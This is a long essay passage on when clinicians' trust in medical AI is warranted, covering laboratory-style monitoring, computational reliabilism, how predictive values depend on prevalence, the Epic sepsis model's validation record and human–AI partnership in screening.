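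Starke and colleagues, in *Intentional machines* (2022), defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is confused and that it is dangerous. They answer the first by pointing to the intentions that people build into a system. For instance, a vendor might set a detector to flag every faint shadow because someone decided that a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. Starke and colleagues divide trust into reliability, competence and intentions. A clinician's trust is well placed if the tool works consistently, does the task well, and serves a purpose she shares.

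A vendor that earns a fee for each follow-up CT might lower its nodule detector's threshold to generate more scans. The tool might be consistent and find plenty of nodules, but a radiologist would still be wrong to trust it. Hatherley could fairly reply that the bad intentions belong to the vendor. Asking about them is still useful, because a radiologist can't tell from a sensitivity figure why someone chose the threshold.

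Ramón Alvarado takes a narrower position in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2023). He argues that AI is a technology for extending what people can know, so the only trust it could deserve is epistemic trust, as a source of information. Cano Abadía and Goisauf point out in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) that he leaves open whether it deserves even that. On this view, trust in a tool is well placed only when someone relies on it for information and it is a good source on the question at hand. A physician who reads a chatbot's answers less critically because it seems considerate has misplaced their trust.

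Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that accuracy alone doesn't make a text-writing system worth relying on. The system must also signal the limits of its competence while the user is deciding whether to rely on it, let the user inspect and contest its output, and treat users and affected communities as people with knowledge of their own. If a system writes in a draft report that the lungs are clear, the radiologist should be able to find out which model examined which image, and whether any model was used to check for nodules. A link to a source isn't enough if the source doesn't support the sentence. Karnatak and colleagues are also right that a user can accept a correct answer for a bad reason, such as its confident tone.

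### Who checks a potassium result

A GP's patient takes a diuretic for high blood pressure. His blood potassium comes back at 3.1 millimoles per litre, a little below the usual range, and the GP changes his prescription without repeating the test. She has never seen the analyser and couldn't say how it works, but in Ferrario and colleagues' terms she fully trusts it.

Laboratory staff check a blood analyser by calibrating it with solutions of known concentration and running control samples alongside patients' blood. Suppose a control should read 4.0 and its readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. About one reading in twenty will fall outside 3.9 to 4.1 by chance, so staff who stopped work every time would get little done. A common rule is to stop if one control is more than three standard deviations out, or if two in a row are more than two out in the same direction. An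 outside body also sends samples to the laboratory without revealing their values, and compares its results with those of other laboratories.

Control samples show that the analyser is working, but they can't show that this patient's blood sample was fit to test. Red cells that burst on the way to the laboratory release potassium, which raises the result even if the analyser is accurate. Laboratories therefore look for signs of burst cells in each sample, and many compare the result with the patient's previous one. The GP also does a little of the checking. If a patient who feels well has a potassium of 6.8, which would be dangerous if true, she arranges an urgent repeat.

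So the GP has delegated the monitoring to people who are better placed to do it. A second test on the same analyser would tell her less about a faulty calibration than the control samples tell the laboratory. For the same to hold of a nodule detector, a hospital would need:

- a test on its own patients' films, from each of its X-ray machines, before anyone acts on the output
- a steady supply of recent films whose answers it has established in some other way, such as a later CT, and a limit agreed in advance at which it stops using the tool
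- a check on every film for blurring, bad positioning or a patient outside the tool's intended range, to do the work of the check for burst cells
- notice from the vendor before each update, and a fresh test afterwards
- an outside scheme that sends the same films to many hospitals and compares the results
- a named person who can switch the tool off, and enough radiologists to read the films when that happens
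- someone the physician can ring when a result makes no sense

Checking an AI diagnostic tool is in some ways harder than checking a potassium analyser. Laboratory staff get a control result within minutes, but it may take months to find out what a shadow on a lung was. Running the same films through the tool every morning won't help much, because software that the vendor has locked should give the same answer to the same film every time, whereas an analyser drifts. The X-ray machines and the patients do change, so the hospital needs to test the tool on new films.

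Detecting a change in a tool's miss rate also requires many confirmed cases. Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of nodules and a hospital confirms 20 nodules a quarter, so it should expect two misses. If the miss rate doubles, it should expect four, but an unchanged detector will also miss four or more in roughly one quarter out of eight. A small hospital would have to pool its results with others or wait a long time for a clear signal.

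Vendors don't always supply the information a hospital would want at the start. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite a study by Fehr and colleagues, which found that public documentation for radiology AI certified for sale in Europe was often very thin and left out details of the training data and the products' limitations. A hospital can ask for these details before it signs a contract, and would be unwise to delegate anything to a tool until it has them.

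### Should someone whose job is to check learn to trust?

The most serious objection is that a radiologist who reads films alongside a detector is there to check it. If trusting the detector means checking it less, a course that teaches her to trust it teaches her to do her job badly. Hanhart and Zohar, who use Ferrario and colleagues' definition of trust, raise this objection to courses in "calibrated trust".

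Ferrario and Loi concede most of it. They argue that patients trust the AI and its user as a pair, and that the pair deserves this trust partly because the user stays critical: "we must trust AI users not to trust AI completely". They describe a dermatologist who disagrees with his software about a skin lesion. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He then checks which parts of the photograph influenced the result most, finds that they are nowhere near the lesion, and goes with his own judgment. Because he checks the software's results, his patient can safely do less checking.

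That case is invented, and a real explanation may not expose the error so clearly, but the reply is sound as far as it goes. *Caveat usor* (2023) offers another defence, arguing that epistemic trust should always come with enough vigilance, because any judgment that something is trustworthy may be wrong. This fits the GP, who doesn't investigate ordinary results but would notice a strange one. It fits the original definition of simple trust less well, since that leaves no room for further checking. Ferrario's newer version fits better because it allows degrees of trust. Bob can trust his software more as he gets to know it, and he still has to carry out the checks his hospital's policy requires.

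Whether reduced checking is acceptable depends on what the hospital relies on the clinician to do. If it relies on a radiologist to catch nodules that the detector misses, she can't decide on her own that the detector is good enough to leave alone. The danger is that she gradually stops checking while everyone else assumes she still does, and patients lose her independent reading without being told. The GP has no duty to recheck the potassium, because the laboratory has taken that duty on. A hospital may reassign the radiologist's duty in the same way, but it should do so openly and put the monitoring in place first.

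Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Zanotti and colleagues observe in *Keep Trusting* (2023) that people readily say they trust a scale and rely on a cardiologist, so ordinary speech won't settle the dispute. Ferrario and Loi agree with Hanhart and Zohar that the dermatologist should keep examining doubtful outputs, but the two pairs disagree about what to call a clinician who does this well.

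The choice of account has some practical consequences. A hospital that defines trust as reduced monitoring can measure it by recording how long radiologists spend on each film, without asking them how they feel about the software. If that time falls and nobody has decided that it should, the hospital has a reason to investigate. On Nickel's account, a clinician has grounds for complaint against a vendor who invited her to act on a bad output, although a well-written contract could give the hospital much the same grounds without mentioning trust.

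The two accounts differ most in practice over tools that act alone, which have little place under Hanhart and Zohar's standard. Under the thinner account, a screening programme can let software clear mammograms, provided that somebody does for the software what the laboratory does for the analyser.

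## The view that measured reliability justifies reliance

A GP can believe a potassium result without knowing how the analyser works, because the analyser is usually right and the laboratory would notice if it weren't. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend much the same attitude towards medical AI. They think physicians can accept a diagnosis from a "black box", a system whose internal steps no human can follow, if they have good evidence that the system is usually right. Their opponents held that physicians shouldn't accept such a diagnosis.

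Durán and Jongsma call this view computational reliabilism. It adapts a theory of knowledge, associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that says a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can know that there is a bus outside without knowing anything about the retina. Their example is an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if a reliable algorithm produced it. A lucky streak isn't enough, because a reliable algorithm, as Durán (2025) explains in *Beyond transparency*, is one that would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases it hasn't met yet. Much of the practical difficulty is deciding which cases are appropriate.

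### Why an explanation may only move the problem

Suppose a system sorts photographs of moles into cancerous and harmless, and nobody can follow its calculations. The developer adds a second program, meant to colour in red the parts of the photograph that most influenced the answer. A dermatologist sees that the mole's ragged edge is red and feels reassured. Durán and Jongsma ask why she should believe the red area shows what the first program did. The second program is also software, and it may ignore something that mattered. She could ask for a third program to explain the second, but she would have the same doubt about the third.

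This argument shows that a picture doesn't guarantee its own accuracy, but it proves less than Durán and Jongsma want. The dermatologist doesn't have to look inside the second program, because somebody can test it, for instance by blacking out the red areas in a thousand photographs and seeing how often the diagnosis changes. If it passes, a reliabilist has as much reason to believe the explanation as to believe the diagnosis. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, also thinks that they undervalue some methods of making models transparent, because they don't distinguish between different kinds of opacity. And some tools need no second program because their workings are already visible, such as a risk score that adds points for age, smoking and family history.

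Durán and Jongsma say that their approach doesn't require transparency, yet later in the same paper they describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. The sensible version of their view is that an explanation is one piece of evidence among several. That leaves open how much an explanation helps a busy clinician, and Hanhart and Zohar cite an experiment in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model.

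### What counts as evidence of reliability

In place of explanations, Durán and Jongsma offer "reliability indicators". They take four from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek, and a nodule detector can illustrate each:

- Verification and validation: developers check the program's calculations against known solutions, and then its output against real data, such as what a later CT scan found.
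- Robustness analysis: they find out whether a result reflects something in the patient or only a quirk of how they built the model.
- A history of successful and failed implementations: they prefer techniques that have worked before and avoid those that haven't.
- Expert knowledge: radiologists and others judge whether the design and the results make medical sense.

Durán and Formanek drew up this list of indicators for computer simulations, and critics objected that it was too general for machine learning. A simulation of blood flow starts from equations that physicists already accept, whereas a nodule detector is trained on thousands of films, each labeled with someone's opinion of what it shows. The quality of those opinions matters at least as much as the quality of the code. Durán and Jongsma had conceded in the original paper that some indicators needed adjusting and others were missing.

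Durán's later chapter extends the list to machine learning and sorts the indicators into three types: technical performance, how well the software fits established scientific concepts and theories, and the debate, testing and replication through which a community comes to accept or reject it.

Durán shows why the first type isn't enough with a 2016 program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It separated the two groups very well. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in calling a man a criminal based on the program's output. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the program had no information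 about either.

A hospital would struggle to use the three types of indicator as a test. Durán admits that he hasn't settled how much weight each indicator deserves or what to do when they conflict. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that an indicator can lose its force as new methods and evidence appear. If a detector did well in its trial but no other hospital has used it, both facts matter under computational reliabilism, but the buyer still has to decide how to weigh them.

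Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, raised a different problem. An algorithm can be right almost every time and still make an occasional error so bad that people should stop calling it reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts that this is a serious challenge. One of its examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside. Durán answers that such errors occur when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. With Ariane 5, engineers hadn't adequately verified the old software for the new flight path.

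That is a good explanation after the event, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to launch. Humphreys' point is still useful in medical practice, because sensitivity counts a missed speck and a missed plum-sized tumour as one error each. A hospital should examine every miss as well as count them, since missing such a large tumour suggests that the tool may not be responding to what radiologists see.

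### The case for accuracy over explanation

Some philosophers have argued that demanding explanations is dangerous. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows the relevant causes, but medicine often works without that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

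On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate tool because people can understand it will miss diseases that the better tool would have found. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several writers had described the preference for interpretable systems as a possible "lethal prejudice". It replies that clinicians may prefer a tool they can understand, and that designers have to take this into account. The reply has some force, since an accurate tool doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it. But it depends on clinicians' preferences, which might change.

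Defenders of accuracy themselves use a case that offers a better reply. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it ranked people with asthma as lower risk than average. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the prediction to decide who could safely go home would have killed some of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

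Defenders of accuracy say that nothing was wrong with the network, because it correctly predicted deaths under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a decision on which nobody had tested it. They are right, and this is a good reason to restrict each tool to the exact task on which it has proved reliable. But the network would have passed any test of accuracy on past patients, and the danger could be seen only by finding out how it used asthma in its predictions. Interpretability is therefore useful evidence, though this does not make it a requirement for every tool. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, reaches a similar conclusion, finding the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

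### From a reliable result to a decision

Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable result is enough to determine what a physician should do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first. Suppose that 20 of every 100 babies the algorithm flags go on to develop sepsis. Treating at once would give antibiotics to 80 babies who didn't need them, and waiting would delay treatment for the 20 who did. Physicians could therefore agree about the algorithm's accuracy and still disagree about when to give antibiotics.

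Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. The physician also has to weigh the harms, and the patient may weigh them differently.

Critics replied that medicine doesn't separate facts from value judgements neatly. An algorithm that labels a newborn "high risk" for sepsis contains somebody's decision about how much risk is high. The physician takes the label as a fact about the baby, although part of it is a judgement about how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are worth one early treatment. Durán and Jongsma come close to this point when they discuss software that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients live. They want the software to show several options with their risks, because such a ranking doesn't suit a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. Similarly, if the sepsis algorithm reported a 20% chance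 instead of "high risk", the physician could choose her own threshold for treatment.

Another criticism concerned tools that can't detect when a case is beyond what they can handle reliably. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept a suggestion from Thomas Grote, one of the critics, that an estimate of the tool's uncertainty could serve as another indicator of reliability. They say their list of indicators was always open to additions, and agree with Grote that such an estimate couldn't establish reliability by itself. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever a tool that seemed reliable fails, the theory's defenders can add the indicator that would have caught the failure.

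### What a positive or clear result is worth

Clinicians usually get evidence of a tool's reliability as a sensitivity and a specificity. For IDx-DR, the autonomous screener for diabetic eye disease, these were 87.2% and 90.7%. The table shows what these figures mean for 1,000 patients in a clinic where 5% have the disease, and in another where 30% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | 5% have the disease | 30% have the disease |
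|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 44 | 262 |
| Diseased but cleared | 6 | 38 |
| Healthy but flagged | 88 | 65 |
| Healthy and cleared | 862 | 635 |
| Share of flagged results that are correct | 33% | 80% |
| Share of clear results that are correct | 99.3% | 94% |

In the first clinic, 50 patients have the disease, and the tool detects 87.2% of them, or about 44. It also wrongly flags 9.3% of the 950 healthy patients, or about 88. Only a third of the about 132 patients it flags are therefore ill. In the second clinic, the same tool is right about four in five of the patients it flags, because many more patients there have the disease and there are fewer healthy ones to flag by mistake.

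With p for the share of patients who have the disease, the chance that a flagged patient is ill is:

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A clinician who doesn't want to do this calculation in her head can use odds. A flag from IDx-DR multiplies the odds of disease by about 9, and a clear result divides them by about 7. In the second clinic, about 94% of clear results are correct, so a patient who receives one still has a 5.7% chance of disease. That is slightly higher than the average patient's chance in the first clinic before testing.

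Whether these values are good enough depends on what happens to flagged patients. Finding 44 people who could lose their sight may justify 88 unnecessary appointments with an eye specialist. But a tool that was wrong about two in three flagged patients would be unacceptable if a flag led straight to treatment.

### Why good figures may not transfer

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one clinic to the next, but often they don't. A clinic may see milder disease, which is harder to detect, or use an older camera. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, though he adds that many of IBM's claims were reportedly exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came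 close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The clinicians could have been mistaken, so this isn't quite evidence that Watson was wrong there, but a hospital would want to know why Watson's outputs differed from theirs.

The philosopher Buijsman asks which cases we should use to measure an algorithm's reliability. Suppose a nodule detector finds 90% of nodules overall but only 60% on bedside films. For a patient in intensive care, 60% is the more relevant figure. If the patient also has fluid on the lungs, the figure for bedside films of such patients would be more relevant still, but the trial may have included only eleven of those films. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases, so the estimate is less certain, and there is no formula for deciding how narrow the group should be.

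A published figure also depends on who decided the right answers. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that counts plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, in bone marrow. A diagnosis of myeloma, a blood cancer, requires plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow cells. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, sometimes by enough to change the diagnosis. If one specialist labels the training images, the software learns to label cells as she does. If several vote, the final labels don't show which cells they disagreed about. So a score of 94% means the software matched the labels 94% of the time, and some of those labels were disputable.

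An overall figure can also hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of a sample. If they make up 5%, software that misses all of them can still classify 95% of the cells correctly. Even a good overall sensitivity for plasma cells can hide failure on an unusual-looking variety that, according to Gitau, is most common in high-grade disease. The patients with the most to lose may then get the least accurate results, and nobody will know until someone calculates the software's accuracy for those patients separately.

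The tool's confidence score may not alert a clinician to an unfamiliar case. Gitau reports that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving high probabilities to answers that are wrong fairly often. Developers can correct some of this by calibration, adjusting the scores until answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. But they can only do that on the cases they have. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a high score can't show a clinician that a case is unlike those on which the tool was tested.

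Software that can answer only "husky" or "wolf" has to divide its confidence between the two, whatever the picture shows. Durán describes a classifier of this kind that had learned to detect snow instead of the animal, so it called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a retinal screener with two possible answers may return a confident "no disease" for an eye condition that was not in its training data. Designers can let a tool decline to answer, which Gitau recommends for doubtful cells. This helps when the tool has low confidence, but it helps less when the tool is highly confident about an unfamiliar case.

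### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a published performance figure failing to hold in a new setting involves sepsis in adults. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from data in their record. In Epic's own studies at three sites, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. In the independent test of 2021, when it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, its AUROC was 0.63.

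The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. An AUROC of 0.63 means that the model ranked the two patients wrongly in more than a third of such pairs. Hanhart and Zohar report an AUROC of about 0.96 for current retinal screeners in everyday use.

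This measure isn't the percentage of patients the model classifies correctly, although Durán describes the face classifier's 0.954 that way. It also doesn't depend on the hospital's alert threshold, so *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, says that hospitals also need the sensitivity and predictive value at the threshold they use.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, confirmed the poor result from 2021. It pooled three external studies covering more than 900,000 cases and got 0.65, though results varied enormously between hospitals. A vendor's own figure isn't always far off. Epic's model for predicting readmissions had a pooled result of 0.70, against the 0.73 that Epic had reported.

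In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest reasons for the sepsis model's failure. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so her own order could raise the score. Another is that developers and outside testers had used different definitions of sepsis.

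Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version everywhere. This is a real improvement, but the results also show how much a hospital still has to find out for itself:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
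|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its flags were correct less often than those in Oregon because fewer of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds differ even more. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. The figures also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

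A sepsis flag that is right one time in eight may justify checking on the patient, even though it doesn't justify believing that he has sepsis. Checking takes a nurse a few minutes, and untreated sepsis can kill. But the checks become a problem when nurses have to make too many of them.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how the method of counting can hide this. They tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Counting by patient, they got an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But this method favors the model. For patients who develop sepsis, it counts only the highest score in the eight hours before and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, so the model has little time to be wrong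 about them. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether a high score was followed by sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm suppresses a later, correct alert. Local tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy. The four tuned systems had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 on a similar hourly basis, though the two teams counted differently.

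The Boston results also show errors concentrating in a subgroup. The model performed about equally well for men and women and fairly similarly across racial groups. Among patients under 34, however, it caught only 35% of sepsis cases, though there were only 54 of them. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% but wrongly flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis.

### Testing a tool before relying on it

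Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025, years after outsiders had shown how badly it could perform. Some may have tested it and found that it worked for their patients, since results differ so much between hospitals.

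Testing is also limited in published research. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review, covers 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients with sepsis. Only 27 reported a test on outside data, and only three had prospective evidence. These are research models, so the numbers don't measure how well companies have tested the products that regulators clear.

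The evidence behind cleared products is uneven. IDx-DR had a dedicated trial before the FDA authorised it, and Hanhart and Zohar cite a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women that tested AI support for reading mammograms. But the headline study for Vara's mammogram software didn't test the certified use. Clearance therefore shows that a regulator was satisfied, and a hospital has to read the study to learn what evidence the regulator accepted.

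Hospitals can run a tool silently to test it without exposing patients to its mistakes. The Boston hospitals had the sepsis model score every patient for eleven weeks without showing the clinical teams any of the scores. After a silent run, staff can compare the scores with what happened to the patients, choose a threshold for alerts, and decide whether they could handle the alerts.

The sepsis evaluation had 1,049 cases from eleven weeks. An eye clinic would find it harder to collect enough cases. If it screens 1,000 patients and 5% have the disease, it can test the tool's sensitivity on only 50 people. If the tool catches 44 of them, its true sensitivity at that clinic could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. A test of this size would show whether the tool was performing very badly, but not whether it was as good there as in its trial.

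None of this requires clinicians to become programmers. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma ask that physicians be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the data that went into it were good enough. Hanhart and Zohar compare the tool to a drug. A doctor needn't know how a chemist makes it, but she must know what it is for, when to avoid it and what harm it can do. Before relying on a diagnostic tool, then, a clinician should be able to state:

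- what the tool looks for, and which related diseases it ignores
- which patients and machines the developers tested it on, and whether this patient and this image resemble them
- who or what supplied the right answers in that test
- its sensitivity and specificity at the threshold her hospital uses
- roughly how common the disease is among patients like this one, and so how often a flag or a clear result is correct
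- any group of patients for whom it does worse
- when her hospital last tested it on its own patients, and whether the vendor has changed it since
- at least one situation in which she would disregard its output

She can't look all of this up between patients. The hospital should put it on one page beside the tool and leave a blank wherever it doesn't have the answer.

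## The view that AI should work as a partner

A one-page sheet of facts suits a nodule detector, which only marks possible nodules on a scan, but it is less help with a language model, because a physician can hold a conversation with one. She can describe a patient, read the list of possible diagnoses, ask why lupus is on it, and add the rash she forgot to mention. On the partner view, software that can converse, give reasons and offer a second opinion is more useful as a member of the team than as an instrument. This view holds that the physician should consult it as she would a colleague, take its answer seriously and argue when she disagrees, though the decision is still hers.

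Professional bodies usually want AI to have a smaller role than that of a partner. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the American Medical Association favours the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians wants AI to support physicians' judgment without displacing it. The difference matters when the physician and the software reach different diagnoses, because she needs a reason to ignore a partner but not an assistant.

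### Following a better source

In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that if AI systems come to outperform practitioners, practitioners will have a "prima facie" obligation to align their verdicts with the software's. Such an obligation holds unless something outweighs it, so a practitioner would need a reason to depart from the software's verdict. Hatherley quotes their claim that a practitioner who knows of a more accurate and reliable source "should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts" with it. We expect this between people. A GP who thinks a mole is harmless, and then hears from a dermatologist that it isn't, would be foolish to stick to her own opinion.

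The partner view doesn't require physicians to align with the software, since a partner's opinion can carry weight without settling the matter. A simple calculation shows why this difference matters. Suppose the software and a physician each judge whether a patient has a nodule. The software is right 90% of the time, the physician is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases, they will agree in 74 and both be right in 72 of those. They will disagree in the other 26, with the software right in 18 and the physician in 8.

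If the physician has to pick one of the two answers, she should side with the software every time. She will be right in 90 cases, and her own opinion will have contributed nothing. But she can usually get more evidence, such as a CT scan. If scans settle all 26 disagreements, she will be right in 98 cases. She gains from having a partner mainly because she can recheck the cases where they disagree, and she can disagree only if she forms an opinion before she sees the software's answer. In practice, their mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

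Bjerring and Busch are not enthusiastic about partnership. They think the obligation to rely on AI causes a problem, because the best systems will often be black boxes. In patient-centred medicine, the doctor and the patient share information, deliberate together and try to reach a common understanding. A doctor who has adopted an AI system's verdict that she can't explain can contribute little to that conversation.

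Defenders of conversational tools argue that language models give reasons. Those reasons help the conversation, but they may be only plausible, so the doctor can't vouch for them. It would be more honest for her to tell the patient how often the software is right and what she found when she looked for herself.

Hatherley uses the name "extensionists" for people who expect AI to extend clinicians' abilities without replacing them, a group that includes supporters of the partner view. He points out that one of the main reasons to want medical AI is to reduce human error, and that it can't do so unless clinicians sometimes give its output more weight than their own intuition. A partnership in which the clinician always overrules the AI when they disagree would therefore not help patients.

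### What "partner" means in practice

People use "partner", "teammate" and "second reader" for quite different arrangements. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and described three broad modes, in which the software assists or acts as a second reader, sorts and allocates cases, or proposes something for a person to verify. The software's mistakes are much easier to catch in some of these arrangements than in others.

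Breast screening has examples of the first two. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, which takes a lot of work when nearly all the women are healthy. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss two attempts to reduce this work. In Norway, Moshina and colleagues ran commercial software on 30,724 past examinations and proposed having it read every examination first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

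In France, Tourasse and colleagues studied software as a "safety-net reader" that checks mammograms already classified as normal or benign for anything people missed. If the software misses something too, the woman is no worse off. Under the Norwegian proposal, software alone would handle low-scoring examinations, so the term "triage partner" overstates the partnership. The large Swedish screening trial used a milder kind of triage, in which software helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination.

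A clinic in Nairobi has tried something closer to the French arrangement in general practice. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, reports on software there that checks clinicians' notes. The clinician writes down her view first, and the software then comments on it. She still has to decide whether the comment is right, but she can compare it with her own opinion.

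In a propose-and-verify arrangement, the software writes a draft, and a person corrects and signs it. Strong and colleagues describe clinical documentation specialists who treat the software's suggested codes as a "rough draft" and take full responsibility for the final version. This attitude is sensible but hard to maintain when the drafts are nearly always right.

Conversational assistants can fit any of these descriptions, depending on whether the clinician or the assistant gives an opinion first. Researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere have tested clinician–AI workflows of this kind in a randomised trial. If a vendor calls its product a "partner", a hospital should therefore ask who gives an opinion first, whether the other party sees it before giving theirs, and what happens when the two disagree.

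### The benefit of the doubt

The objection to partnership is that we are generous to our partners. If a colleague of ten years writes something surprising in a report, a radiologist's first thought is that he must have seen something. Applied to software, the argument runs as follows:

1. People give a partner the benefit of the doubt.
2. A radiologist who gives software the benefit of the doubt will assume, when its output surprises her, that there is a good reason for it.
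3. She will therefore examine the evidence less often.
4. Her signature will still lead the physician and the patient to believe that she examined it.
5. They will rely on a check that nobody made.

This is a good argument, but less checking isn't always so harmful. In the earlier example, a tool that misses 10% of nodules and a radiologist who independently misses 20% together miss 2%. If having a partner makes her careless and she misses 40%, together they still miss only 4%, which is better than either would do alone.

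The partnership fails when the radiologist starts to miss abnormalities on the same films as the tool, so a careless radiologist who forms her own opinion helps the patient more than a careful one who adopts the tool's. Their misses can start to overlap if, for example, she sees that the tool has marked nothing and then looks at the film expecting to find nothing.

Calling the software an instrument would not obviously make clinicians check it more carefully, because people question instruments even less than they question colleagues. A GP can safely accept a potassium result without question because the laboratory runs control samples on the analyser all day. A partnership is meant to protect patients differently, by having the clinician and the software catch each other's mistakes, but it offers very little protection if one of them has stopped checking.

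With any diagnostic tool, a radiologist with forty films left to read may sign a report without looking at the film. But calling the software a partner gives her an excuse, because she can tell herself that two of them have read the film.

### Changing only the name on the advice

Researchers can test whether clinicians give software the same benefit of the doubt by showing everyone the same advice and changing only the label that says where it came from.

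In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians X-rays to diagnose, along with advice that was sometimes wrong. People had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate, by about the same amount whether or not it carried the AI label. Because the study is five years old and its "AI" was fictional, it doesn't show how well current software performs.

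A follow-up experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), used only correct advice. Physicians rated the advice's quality higher when it was labeled as coming from AI than when it was labeled as coming from human radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that, with the AI label, physicians who weren't radiologists did 5.66% better at diagnosis and radiologists 3.41% better, though only the first difference was statistically significant. Because all the advice was correct, a physician who accepted it without checking would also have done very well.

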